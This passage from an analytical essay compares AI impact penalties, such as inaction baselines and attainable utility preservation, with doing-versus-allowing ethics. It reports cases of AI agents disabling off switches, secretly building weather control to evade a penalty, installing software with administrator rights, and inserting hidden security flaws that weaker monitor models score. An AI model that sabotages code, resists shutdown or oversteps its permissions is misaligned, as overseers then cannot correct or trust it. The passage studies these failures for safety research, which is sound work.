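The fourth world shows the weakness of this method. Alice had never been near the vase, so the agent could not infer from the intact vase whether she cared about it. When Shah and colleagues made the agent consider every place where Alice might have started, it did avoid the vase, because some routes from those places would have taken her past it.

### Where the arrangement gives no guidance

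Bostrom and Ord consider a similar defence based on evolution, which may have tuned some human traits to their best values. They accept it for the ratio of heart size to body size but not for intelligence. The defence requires that evolution had enough time, that the trade-offs have not changed since, and that what helped our ancestors reproduce is also good for us now. We can ask similar questions about a world that people have arranged:

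- Did people control this part of the world? Nobody arranged for the asteroid to come. The city's present state reflects what people want, but its default future does not.
- Are the trade-offs still the same? A region may have 100 deaths a year because that was the best its hospitals could manage. If a new agent could prevent ten of them cheaply, the old figure tells us little about what people would choose now.
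- Did the people who arranged it include everyone it affects? A town hall with steps and no ramp suits the people who built it. A robot that treats the building as evidence of what people want may learn that they like steps. An absolute penalty also discourages adding a ramp as much as removing one.

Shah and colleagues suggest treating an environment as the work of several people with different goals. They expect these people to share prohibitions such as "don't break vases" but to have different tasks. This would help when people had different aims, but it wouldn't help someone who never had a say in how the environment was arranged.

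They also point out that people want oxygen in the air but didn't put it there. Their method would miss this preference, while an impact penalty might still protect the oxygen. Marklund and colleagues use this example in explaining why the world without the agent tends to suit people. People have improved it and will keep improving it, and evolution has fitted their needs to it. In a gridworld built on the first two of these assumptions, they calculate a value of about 7.8 for the course of events without an agent, compared with 0 for a course of events unrelated to what people want. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from later improvements.

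These are averages over what a designer might expect before knowing the details. Marklund and colleagues mention a contrived case in which the world starts out bad and people make it worse, so the value without an agent is negative. A rare asteroid would hardly change the average, so the average is a poor guide for an agent that has already seen the asteroid, though it is a reasonable one for an agent with no specific information.

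Such an agent could look at other evidence. People have built telescopes and tracked most of the asteroids that could threaten them, and in 2022 NASA successfully tested a way to redirect an asteroid. If the agent reasoned about the telescopes as Shah and colleagues' agent reasoned about the missing battery, it would probably conclude that people want the city saved.

### A reference point or a standard of value

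Defenders of impact penalties can also reply that the reversal test rests on a misunderstanding of the baseline. A designer can measure an agent's effects from the default without approving of the default, just as measuring a mountain's height from sea level doesn't imply that sea level is the best place to be. Marklund and colleagues also separate measuring an agent's impact from judging its performance, and they use the value of the world without the agent to judge performance.

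The two uses of the baseline give opposite results for the asteroid. Suppose the world is worth 8 if the city survives and 1 if it doesn't. When the baseline is a reference value, an agent that deflects the asteroid does 7 better than the default, and an agent that ignores it matches the default. When the baseline is used in an absolute measure of impact, deflecting the asteroid loses 100 points and ignoring it loses none.

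With a low reference value, Marklund and colleagues' definition can miss harm that an agent does. An agent that saved the city and then destroyed half of what it had saved might bring the world to a value of 4. That is still above the reference value of 1, so its performance would not count as detrimental.

The reply answers the reversal test in its original form. Under the test, a designer has to explain why 100 deaths should be better than 90, but a designer who uses the baseline only to measure change never said that it was. This designer cares about how much the agent changes the world, and that amount cannot go below zero, so there is no opposite direction to consider. Bostrom and Ord allow for a similar answer from Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much influence over their children. Sandel seems to think that parents should have even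 less influence than they have now, so his view may pass the test.

But the designer subtracts the measured change from the agent's reward, so the agent avoids change as it would avoid something bad. The designer still needs a reason to want this agent to change little, and there are good ones, such as uncertainty about what people want and the danger that a powerful agent will make a mistake nobody can correct. (Designers penalize gains partly for this last reason, to keep an agent from acquiring the means to resist correction.) These reasons are about who should decide on a change, and they are much weaker once the people affected have decided that they want it.

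An agent could therefore warn people and leave the decision to them. Under an absolute measure, even a warning can incur a large penalty. If the inaction rollout lets people respond to the warning and they deflect the asteroid, the agent loses the same 100 points as if it had deflected the asteroid itself. Under a decrease-only measure, the warning adds nothing to the penalty, but the agent has no reason to give it unless the designer provides one.

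The designer's program already has to predict what happens if the agent does nothing, so it has the information needed for a warning. It could compare that prediction with the current state of the world and report any very large loss to the operators, without giving the agent a reason to prevent the loss. With a sensible threshold, it would report the asteroid but leave out trivial losses such as somebody's lunch.

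## Weather and other chaotic systems: when every action has a large impact

Weather is chaotic, meaning tiny differences soon grow into large ones. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air, and months later storms may strike different places than if it had stood still. Nearly everything the robot does therefore has an enormous impact when compared with an inaction baseline.

Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds. A child with different genes is then born, and everything that follows from that child's life is different too. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They think this should count as a low impact, because many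 minor things could have swung such an election.

Neither inaction baseline avoids the problem. Under initial inaction, the actual world and the baseline world diverge from the agent's first movement. Under stepwise inaction, a single action is enough to produce a large difference if the inaction rollouts are long enough. The vase and sushi gridworlds contained no weather or other chaotic systems, so experiments in them could not reveal this.

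### Paralysis and permissiveness

Suppose a storm will ruin one of twenty coastal towns next year. Each town is equally likely to be hit, and anything the agent does now, however small, causes the town to be picked again at random. The deviation is 1 if the ruined town differs from the one in the baseline, and 0 if it is the same.

An agent that runs an errand in the ordinary way has a 1 in 20 chance of not changing where the storm strikes, so its expected deviation is 0.95. If it instead took a shortcut that floods an inland town, the world would certainly differ from how it would otherwise have been, so the deviation would be 1. The errand earns 10 points, and the shortcut saves fuel worth another 0.5.

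| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Does nothing | Ordinary way | Harmful shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 − 19 = −9 | 10.5 − 20 = −9.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 − 4.75 = 5.25 | 10.5 − 5 = 5.5 |

With the higher weight, the agent does nothing. This is paralysis, and Lindner and colleagues call its cause an inaction incentive. With the lower weight, the agent floods a town to gain a quarter of a point. Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for this failure, in Arbital, is chaotic permissiveness. If any butterfly rearranges the whole atmosphere anyway, an agent might as well rearrange it to suit itself. An agent that could steer the storm to a town of its choice would have a deviation of 0.95, the same as if it had gone out for milk. (A decrease-only measure gives the same figures, because it counts the town that suffers and ignores the one that escapes.)

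In this example, a weight is safe only if $\beta$ is between 10 and about 10.5. The ordinary way beats the shortcut above that range's lower limit and beats doing nothing below its upper limit. If ordinary actions had a deviation of 0.05, as they might in calmer surroundings, any weight between about 0.5 and 200 would work. If they had a deviation of 0.96, no weight would work. Armstrong and Levinstein warned more generally that a designer who starts with a very high weight and gradually lowers it might see the AI do nothing for a million steps, then skip the safe range and become dangerous on the next step.

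Lindner and colleagues add that the problem is serious only when ordinary actions, such as moving around, set off these changes. If only firing a weapon set them off, a heavy penalty would barely hinder the agent's work. They also expect the inaction incentive to grow as agents get better at predicting the results of their actions. Making agents worse at prediction isn't a good solution, because they need to foresee side effects to avoid them.

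Yudkowsky worried that the problem might appear only after testing. During training, an agent may have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect few things, so the penalty works. Later it may learn that every action affects everything. All its options then carry the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences its choices. He also described an agent that secretly builds a weather-control system during one task so that its actions in the next will disturb the weather less.

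### The paralysis argument

People who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it may face a similar problem. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, argue that this view, together with a few others that usually accompany it, implies that we should do as little as possible. The argument has four main premises:

1. Everyday actions have a great many distant effects that nobody can foresee, and many of these are harms.
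2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it.
3. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons for providing benefits of the same size.
4. Reasons for providing a benefit are no stronger than reasons for letting it happen.

To support the first premise, they consider a drive to the supermarket. It slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can decide which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, so the trip may lead to the birth of a different person. The actions of that person and all their descendants are partly results of the trip. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so each extra motorist has roughly a 1 percent chance of being in a fatal accident. These deaths add up over the generations. The trip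 also prevents deaths in the same way.

The third premise explains a case from Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, but can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think it would be wrong to run the person over. The second premise alone doesn't explain why, because the driver would be actively saving the five as well as killing the one.

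For the fourth premise, suppose you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved. That would be hard to explain if benefits counted for much more when you provided them yourself.

Suppose that, over the centuries, the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. Each death the driver causes counts as −2, each death the driver allows as −1, and each life the driver saves or lets continue as +1. The trip scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If the driver stays at home, the first 1,000 people live and the other 1,000 die, so the score is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The milk is worth too little to make up the difference. A consequentialist would count every death equally, so the distant effects would cancel out and the choice would depend only on the milk.

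An impact penalty with an inaction baseline and a decrease-only measure contains an extreme version of these premises, since it doesn't penalize the agent for harm it allows or credit it for benefits it provides. Permissiveness also has a moral counterpart. If a trip to the shop already causes 1,000 deaths, running somebody over on the way only raises the total to 1,001.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that we should sit still is absurd, and that anyone who accepts the premises has to give something up. They prefer to escape it by trying to improve the very long-term future, because the expected benefits may be large enough to offset the distant harms. But this permits very little else, since to escape paralysis, they write, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity".

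### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the distant harms are not the driver's doing, because they come about through other people's choices or through an extremely complicated series of events. MacAskill and Mogensen answer the first point with the example of an arms dealer who supplies a brutal dictator. For the second, they imagine a magician's box with millions of moving parts. If you press its button and someone in the front row dies, you have killed that person, even if you know little about how the box works.

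Another objection is that an act can't make people worse off if they would never have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many of the victims would have existed anyway. A driver who was born because of your trip may run over someone whose birth had nothing to do with it. MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before the trip affects only people who exist because of it.

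Staying still might also count as doing harm, as it does on Bennett's account when Henry lets the dust settle on the circuit. The exact future that follows from staying still likewise depends on not moving. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that each individual event in that future might have happened anyway. They aren't fully confident that their argument requires stillness, but they suspect that it would otherwise require something nearly as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never making plans. A designer avoids this question by stipulating which action is the no-op.

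The doctrine of double effect offers a different reply. As *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports, David O'Brien suggested limiting the special rule against harm to harms that people intend or use as a means. Shoppers don't intend the distant deaths, so they could go on shopping. But the driver on the narrow path doesn't intend to kill anyone either, so this limit would remove the usual objection to running the person over. In the storm example, the flood from the shortcut is also a by-product, so the doctrine's rule about intention would not distinguish the shortcut from the ordinary errand.

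*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has shown that harms outweigh benefits by enough to produce paralysis. Most lives may contain enough good to make up for the harm, even if harm counts double. This reply overlooks what happens if the driver stays at home. The people born in that case will presumably have equally good lives, and the driver will only have allowed the harms in them, so staying at home still counts as better.

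The post also points out that having a child is a gamble of the same kind, so the argument would forbid that too. Most defenders of the rule against harm don't accept this, but MacAskill and Mogensen could welcome it as one more absurd result. Their solution, working for posterity, faces a more damaging objection. Anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes astronomical suffering more likely, so if harms count for much more than benefits, working for posterity may be forbidden as well.

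### Counting only foreseeable effects

Designers and moral philosophers can use similar remedies. The table below applies them to the errand, the shortcut and two further acts: steering the storm to a town the agent chooses, and causing a leak that will ruin one of twenty other towns with equal probability.

| What the deviation counts | Ordinary errand | Steering the storm | Flooding the inland town | Leak |
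|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which towns end up ruined | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Only towns whose risk rises by more than half | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| How many towns end up ruined | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The rise in each town's risk, added up | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

Counting only the effects an agent can foresee would remove the penalty for the errand, because beforehand each coastal town has the same 5 percent risk whether the agent goes out or not. But it would also remove the penalty for the leak, since nobody can tell which town it will ruin. Yudkowsky raised this worry, asking whether a penalty on foreseeable impact would let an agent release poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt.

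James Lenman has proposed a similar limit in ethics. On his view, effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee usually have no bearing on whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen ask how likely an effect must be to count as foreseeable. A cut-off just high enough to permit pressing a button that might kill one person would also permit pressing a button with the same chance of killing a million. The cut-off therefore has to fall as the harm grows, which means weighing harms by their probability, as the paralysis argument already does.

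Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, finds another problem with this reply. Shoppers can foresee that they will cause some harms, even if they can't foresee which ones. Someone who knows only that a chemical will eventually turn poisonous has a strong reason not to tip it into a well, even without any idea of who will drink the water or when.

### Describing the world more coarsely

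Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by a long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they match on every item, wherever their atoms are. The list might need billions of items, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. If $V$ is one possible set of values for the whole list, and $X$ means that the AI is on, the penalty is

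$$R = \max_V \big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The formula also compares probabilities instead of actual outcomes. This handles the example of the voter's breakfast, because nobody could have predicted that apricots would favor Alice.

However, the formula becomes weaker as the list grows. Suppose the list has twenty items that behave like coin tosses and one that the AI is certain to change. Each complete set of values then has a probability of at most about one in a million, so $R$ is no larger than that. A designer could avoid this by comparing the items one at a time.

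Coarse descriptions work when the large-scale pattern stays steady while the details change. For example, a robot's walk may change next month's storms without noticeably changing the number of storms in a decade. MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos a red herring in the moral debate. They note that chaotic systems are often disordered in their details but orderly on a large scale, and that systems that aren't chaotic can also be very sensitive to where they start.

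But a description that only counts ruined towns also ignores which towns are ruined, so the agent can steer the storm from one town to another without penalty. The AI that cured cancer and then killed other people to keep the number of deaths steady exploited the same weakness. Lindner and colleagues add that chaos can still affect coarse features, such as the weather on a particular day, and that an advanced AI might replace the designer's features with its own.

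The designer also has to choose the right features. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that calculates that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would count as trivial in comparison. They conclude that the designer has to specify, at least roughly, what matters to people.

The forum post uses something like a coarse description in ethics. Suppose Eric is on his way to rob a bank, and you unknowingly cut him off in traffic, so he robs it a few minutes later than he planned. You have affected the details of the robbery, but you haven't harmed its victims, because a robbery of that kind would have happened anyway. The post suggests that the other drivers would likewise have had children anyway, with broadly similar lives. The comparison is weakest on the point that matters for the paralysis argument,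 because Eric robs the same people either way, while the trip to the supermarket changes who dies.

### Judging acts by everyone's prospects beforehand

Unruh's own solution is to ask whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm, judged at the time of acting. Suppose a rock lies on the rail of a motorway bridge and will probably fall. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If it hits a car, she has done harm, but she hasn't made any driver less safe. This seems much easier to justify than putting a rock on an empty rail. Unruh thinks everyday actions are like replacing the rock, because a trip to the shop is as likely to prevent any given future person's early death as to cause it.

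For an impact penalty, the corresponding measure is

$$d = \sum_i \max\big(p_i(\text{action}) - p_i(\text{no-op}),\, 0\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the risk to town $i$, or to person $i$. This is the only measure in the table that ignores the errand and still counts the other three acts. The leak has a deviation of 1, because it adds 5 percent to the risk of each of twenty towns. With $\beta = 5$, the ordinary errand scores 10 and the shortcut 5.5, and any weight above 0.5 keeps the agent from flooding the inland town.

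MacAskill and Mogensen reject this kind of solution because of an example from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more than one death among the patients on board. Everyone in the town would have a better chance of survival, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh replies that each kind of harm counts separately. The ambulance raises everyone's risk of being run over, and a lower risk of dying for lack of treatment doesn't cancel that. A designer who followed Unruh would have to decide which harms count as the same kind.

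A harder case comes from Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases*, which *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* summarizes. A train is about to kill two people, and pushing a third off a bridge would stop it. All three are in suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. If each is equally likely to be in any position, the push lowers everyone's risk of death from two thirds to one third. If we judge harm by each person's prospects, the push harms nobody, but defenders of the rule against harm usually say it is wrong. Unruh's reply about the ambulance may not help here, because the train kills the victims either way.

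Prospects can also hide what an agent does on a particular occasion. Suppose a visitor would knock over a vase 10 percent of the time. An agent could always keep the visitor out, then smash the vase 10 percent of the time. The risk to the vase would stay the same, so a measure based only on the vase would give no penalty.

What counts as a rise in risk depends on how much the agent knows. Suppose it can get a perfect forecast, which shows that its errand will move the storm from one town to another. The second town's risk rises from 0 to 1, and with $\beta = 5$ the errand scores 5 instead of 10. Unless the agent can find a way of walking that leaves the storm where it was, it does better by refusing the forecast, even if the forecast is free. A commenter on the forum post predicts that people who judge acts by individual risks might similarly try to avoid finding out who will be harmed.

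The designer could remove this incentive by computing the penalty from an ordinary weather forecast, whatever the agent knows. But an agent with a better forecast could then steer the storm to any town without penalty.

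## A factory robot with faulty instructions: protecting options or respecting limits on harm

The remedies for the weather problem all require a designer to decide which features to protect, such as towns at risk of flooding. Turner and colleagues looked for a penalty that doesn't require this decision. Their example is a factory robot whose designers have given it a slightly wrong reward. If the mistake only sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward and lose little. If the robot breaks an expensive machine on the way, the correction comes too late, because the robot may need that machine to do what the designers intended.

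Nobody knows in advance what the correct reward is, but some accidents make many possible rewards harder to achieve. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs the parts it makes. A robot that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one.

### Attainable utility preservation

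The resulting method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ that it doesn't try to maximize. For each one, the robot learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$, the total reward it could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. The penalty compares these values with the values after a no-op, $\varnothing$:

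$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

The robot then maximizes

$$R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}.$$

Here $R$ is the task reward for the action, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty, as $\beta$ was in earlier examples. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

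Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 after a no-op. If it pushes a crate into a corner, the first goal falls to 4 and the second rises to 13. The changes of 6 and 3 add up to a penalty of 9, which is divided by the scale of 20 and multiplied by $\lambda = 0.67$, reducing the robot's reward by about 0.30. A version that penalizes only decreases would count only the 6 and reduce the reward by about 0.20.

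### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. They drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random for each trial, giving every state a number between 0 and 1, so the auxiliary goals contained no information about what the designers wanted. They averaged the results of the basic learning agent over 50 trials. An agent earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 points, which it never saw, if it caused the side effect that the world was designed to test:

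- In the crate world, the agent can push a crate into a corner and never get it out again.
- In the person world, somebody paces across the agent's path and the agent can bump into them.
- In the off-switch world, the agent gets shut down before it can finish unless it disables the switch within two steps. The best result is an unfinished task.
- The vase world is the conveyor belt with the vase, which tests for offsetting.
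- In the pallet world, a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent can block it, which is interference.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP without a model | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
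| AUP, initial inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, decrease-only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The agent without a model learned its values by trial and error and could not run inaction rollouts, which helps explain why it disabled the off switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with later points discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. If the agent disables the switch now, this goal is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. If it does nothing for one step, the goal is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1. In an inaction rollout, the agent would keep doing nothing and be shut down, so the difference would be about 250.

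The agent without a model left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, but at those weights it no longer finished its task in any world where reaching the goal ends the run. Ending the run reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase or decrease together. This is perhaps unsurprising in small grids, where a crate in a corner blocks almost every goal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that the method also works in larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules produce complicated patterns.

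*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* tested more directly whether the agent stays able to pursue goals it has never seen. The test let an agent act for ten steps, then gave it a new reward and measured how well it could do overall. With 1,000 random rewards, the AUP agent beat an ordinary agent in 780 cases in the crate world but in only 493 in the person world, where the median difference was close to zero. In both worlds, it did far better when the new reward was the one the designers intended, and only slightly worse than the ordinary agent when the reward was the exact opposite. So AUP's random goals protected the designers' goal well in these two worlds, but the evidence that they protect goals in general is mixed.

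### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The bonus for future tasks that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 starts from a similar thought. Side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place, and a robot that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. In a deterministic world, the basic bonus is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{N_i(s)},$$

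where $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach state $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps this would take. $D(s)$ is 1 once the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before then. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a task ten steps away contributes about 0.90 times its probability, and an impossible task contributes nothing. Krakovna and colleagues made every state equally likely to be the next goal, so their bonus doesn't require knowledge of people's values either.

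A simpler bonus rewards only the ability to return to the starting state, so it has the same weakness as the unreachability measure once the task requires an irreversible step. In one gridworld, the agent had to push a box to get past it, and pushing it in either direction made the starting state unreachable. An agent with the simpler bonus therefore took the quickest route, pushing the box into a corner. The agent with the future-task bonus pushed it sideways, because some possible tasks involved moving the box again.

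The same thing happened in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, where the simpler bonus led to two side effects per run and the future-task bonus led to none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the bonus still caused 1.04 side effects per run on average, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus.

### Two reasons for the same penalty

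Turner and colleagues defend their penalty by pointing out that designers may have chosen the wrong reward. On this view, options are valuable because of what someone may later want to do with them. The defence is consequentialist, and better knowledge of what people want could in principle make the penalty unnecessary.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest another reading by describing their method as a way to turn the rule "do no harm" into a rule about which options remain open. If "do no harm" is a duty of the kind Foot described, the agent should avoid damaging what belongs to other people even when doing so would lead to a better result. This defence loses much of its support if Rachels is right that letting harm happen is as bad as causing it, but the argument from uncertainty is unaffected.

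*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* provides a precise version of the argument from uncertainty. Suppose that at each step there is a probability $p$ that people reveal the true reward. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V_R(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V_R(s_i)\,\big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the possible rewards, $V_R(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from state $s$ if $R$ turned out to be the true one, and $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state it would be in if it had followed a baseline policy such as doing nothing. (The full formula also averages over the states the baseline policy might have led to.)

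The initial inaction baseline in this apparent impact penalty has no effect on what the agent does. The agent cannot change $V_R(s_i^{\varnothing})$, so that term subtracts the same amount from every plan. The same is true of any other baseline policy. A draught that breaks a vase lowers $V_R(s_i)$ exactly as much as the agent would by breaking it.

The argument from uncertainty therefore doesn't support the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Designers who want the initial inaction baseline to influence the agent have to add something else, such as the absolute value in AUP. A duty not to harm would explain why damage the agent causes should count for more than damage a draught causes, but it doesn't explain why options should be the measure.

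### Damage that costs the agent no options

The factory robot might also clean its brushes and let the solvent drain into a neighbour's well. If neither of its two auxiliary goals involves the well, both are still worth 10 afterwards and the penalty is zero, even though polluting the well violates a duty not to harm.

Someone who defends the penalty as a way of protecting options can reply that the neighbour's options matter too, and that the robot's abilities were only a stand-in for people's. The designer could then add goals that depend on the well. But the designer would have to know something about who lives nearby and what they need, and random goals were attractive because they required no such knowledge.

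A measure of later options can't count pain that leaves those options unchanged. A robot that bumps into a worker may cause an hour of pain, after which the worker can do everything as before. A consequentialist who knew what people value would count that pain. The person world does not test whether an agent avoids causing such pain, because a collision there removes the person from the grid. The agent may therefore avoid the person because a collision would change the states it can reach, which is also why it keeps the crate out of the corner.

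### Power that harms nobody

Suppose instead that the robot finds a master key, and each of its auxiliary goals rises from 10 to 15. AUP subtracts $0.67 \times 10/20$, or about a third of a point. A duty not to harm gives no reason for this penalty, since nobody is worse off. The formula from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* would even reward the robot for taking the key, because more options raise $V_R(s_i)$. The same paper warns that an agent with more power might stop people from correcting it.

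Turner and colleagues penalize gains for this reason. The robot must still be able to carry out the correct instructions, and the designers must still be able to give them. Turner later proved that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. The penalty on gains therefore protects people's options against growth in the agent's. This reason is still consequentialist, but it depends on who holds the options as well as how many there are. A duty not to take control without permission would support the same penalty.

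Agents that operate computers already take extra powers of this kind. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) classifies cases in which ordinary requests led to unsafe behavior. In 7.8 percent of them, the request implied that success mattered more than leaving the system alone, and the agent took steps such as installing software with administrator rights. In another 17.6 percent, a request to keep something working or up to date led to lasting changes, such as background processes that nobody was managing. An extra program may harm nobody, and a decrease-only measure would not count it unless it also took something away.

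### One worker's loss and nine workers' gain

We can also give the robot ten auxiliary goals, one for each worker, and let each be worth 10 after a no-op. If the robot removed one worker's bench to make room for a shared machine, that worker's goal would fall to 0 and the other nine would rise to 12. The scale is 100.

| What the measure counts | Change | Effect on the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
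| Gains minus losses | 18 − 10 = 8 | Gains 0.05 |
| Losses only | 10 | Loses 0.07 |
| Gains and losses added together | 28 | Loses 0.19 |

The argument from uncertainty favors the first row, where the robot has a reason to remove the bench even if its task doesn't require it. The second row is closer to a duty, because the nine workers' gains can't make up for the tenth worker's loss. The 2020 bonus with a baseline policy works in much the same way. In a deterministic world, the agent earns $\min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$ for each future task, where $n$ is its distance from the goal and $n'$ is the distance it would have had after following the baseline policy. The agent therefore can't make up for a loss on one task by doing better than the baseline on another.

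Even so, under the second row the robot will remove the bench for any task reward above 0.07. Foot thought that negative rights could be outweighed, but hardly by a reward that small. AUP uses the third row, which penalizes the robot for the nine workers' gains. Neither a duty not to harm nor the value of options explains this penalty, unless the gains also give the robot more power.

### When designers know the reward is right

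*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* proves that once the agent has learned the true reward, it can do no better than maximize it. The penalty then has no use. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest that $\lambda$ loosely reflects how wrong the designers think the reward might be, which implies a value of zero when they are certain it is right. This defence also passes the reversal test, because the designer never has to claim that the present state of the world is best.

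Whether a duty not to harm would still require a penalty depends on what the "right" reward includes. In the formal argument, the reward depends only on the state of the world. The robot described earlier can save five falling vases only by smashing a sixth, which belongs to a neighbour. If each broken vase counts equally, a world with one broken vase scores higher than one with five, so the robot smashes the neighbour's vase. Someone who believes in the duty would say either that the penalty should stay or that this reward was never right, because it leaves out who broke what.

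A designer could record in the state which vases the robot had broken and lower the reward for each one. The duty would then be part of the reward, and the robot wouldn't need a separate penalty. But the designer would have to specify the duty, including whose property it covers and when an owner's consent lifts it. For now, designers are rarely certain about a reward, so both justifications support some penalty. As their confidence grows, only the argument from uncertainty gives them a reason to keep lowering $\lambda$.

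### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend AUP by adjusting $\lambda$ according to results instead of beliefs. They also replace the auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers, such as smaller language models, each of which gives every proposed action a score $q_i$. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

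$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where $U$ is its own estimate of the action's usefulness and $a_0$ is a baseline action. After each step, the program observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The designer chooses the target average loss $\alpha$ and a factor $\eta$ that scales the adjustments. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, one full violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless steps cancel one violation.

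Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $T$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. If $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\bar\lambda = 3$, the limit is about 8.7 percent after 300 steps and 5.4 percent after 3,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent meets, so it holds even if somebody chooses them to cause trouble.

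It does assume that the baseline action is harmless. This makes the baseline closer to the safe policy that Lindner and colleagues wanted than to the no-op in most impact penalties, which represents what happens by default. The assumption matters in the flood gate example, because if the baseline action were letting go of the lever, each flood would raise $\lambda$, which would make the robot even more likely to let go.

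In the main test, a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, using a different amount of effort for each patch. Half the time, on average, the agent had a secret instruction to insert a security flaw in the high-effort patch. It never had this instruction for the low-effort patch, which served as the baseline. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

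| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker models kept the share of flawed patches close to the target, but doing so held back their performance. At the 5 percent target, the share of problems the agent solved was only 2.3 percentage points higher than if it had always submitted its least careful work. Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline with a target of 10 percent, and the share of flawed patches stayed between 9.8 and 11.1 percent.

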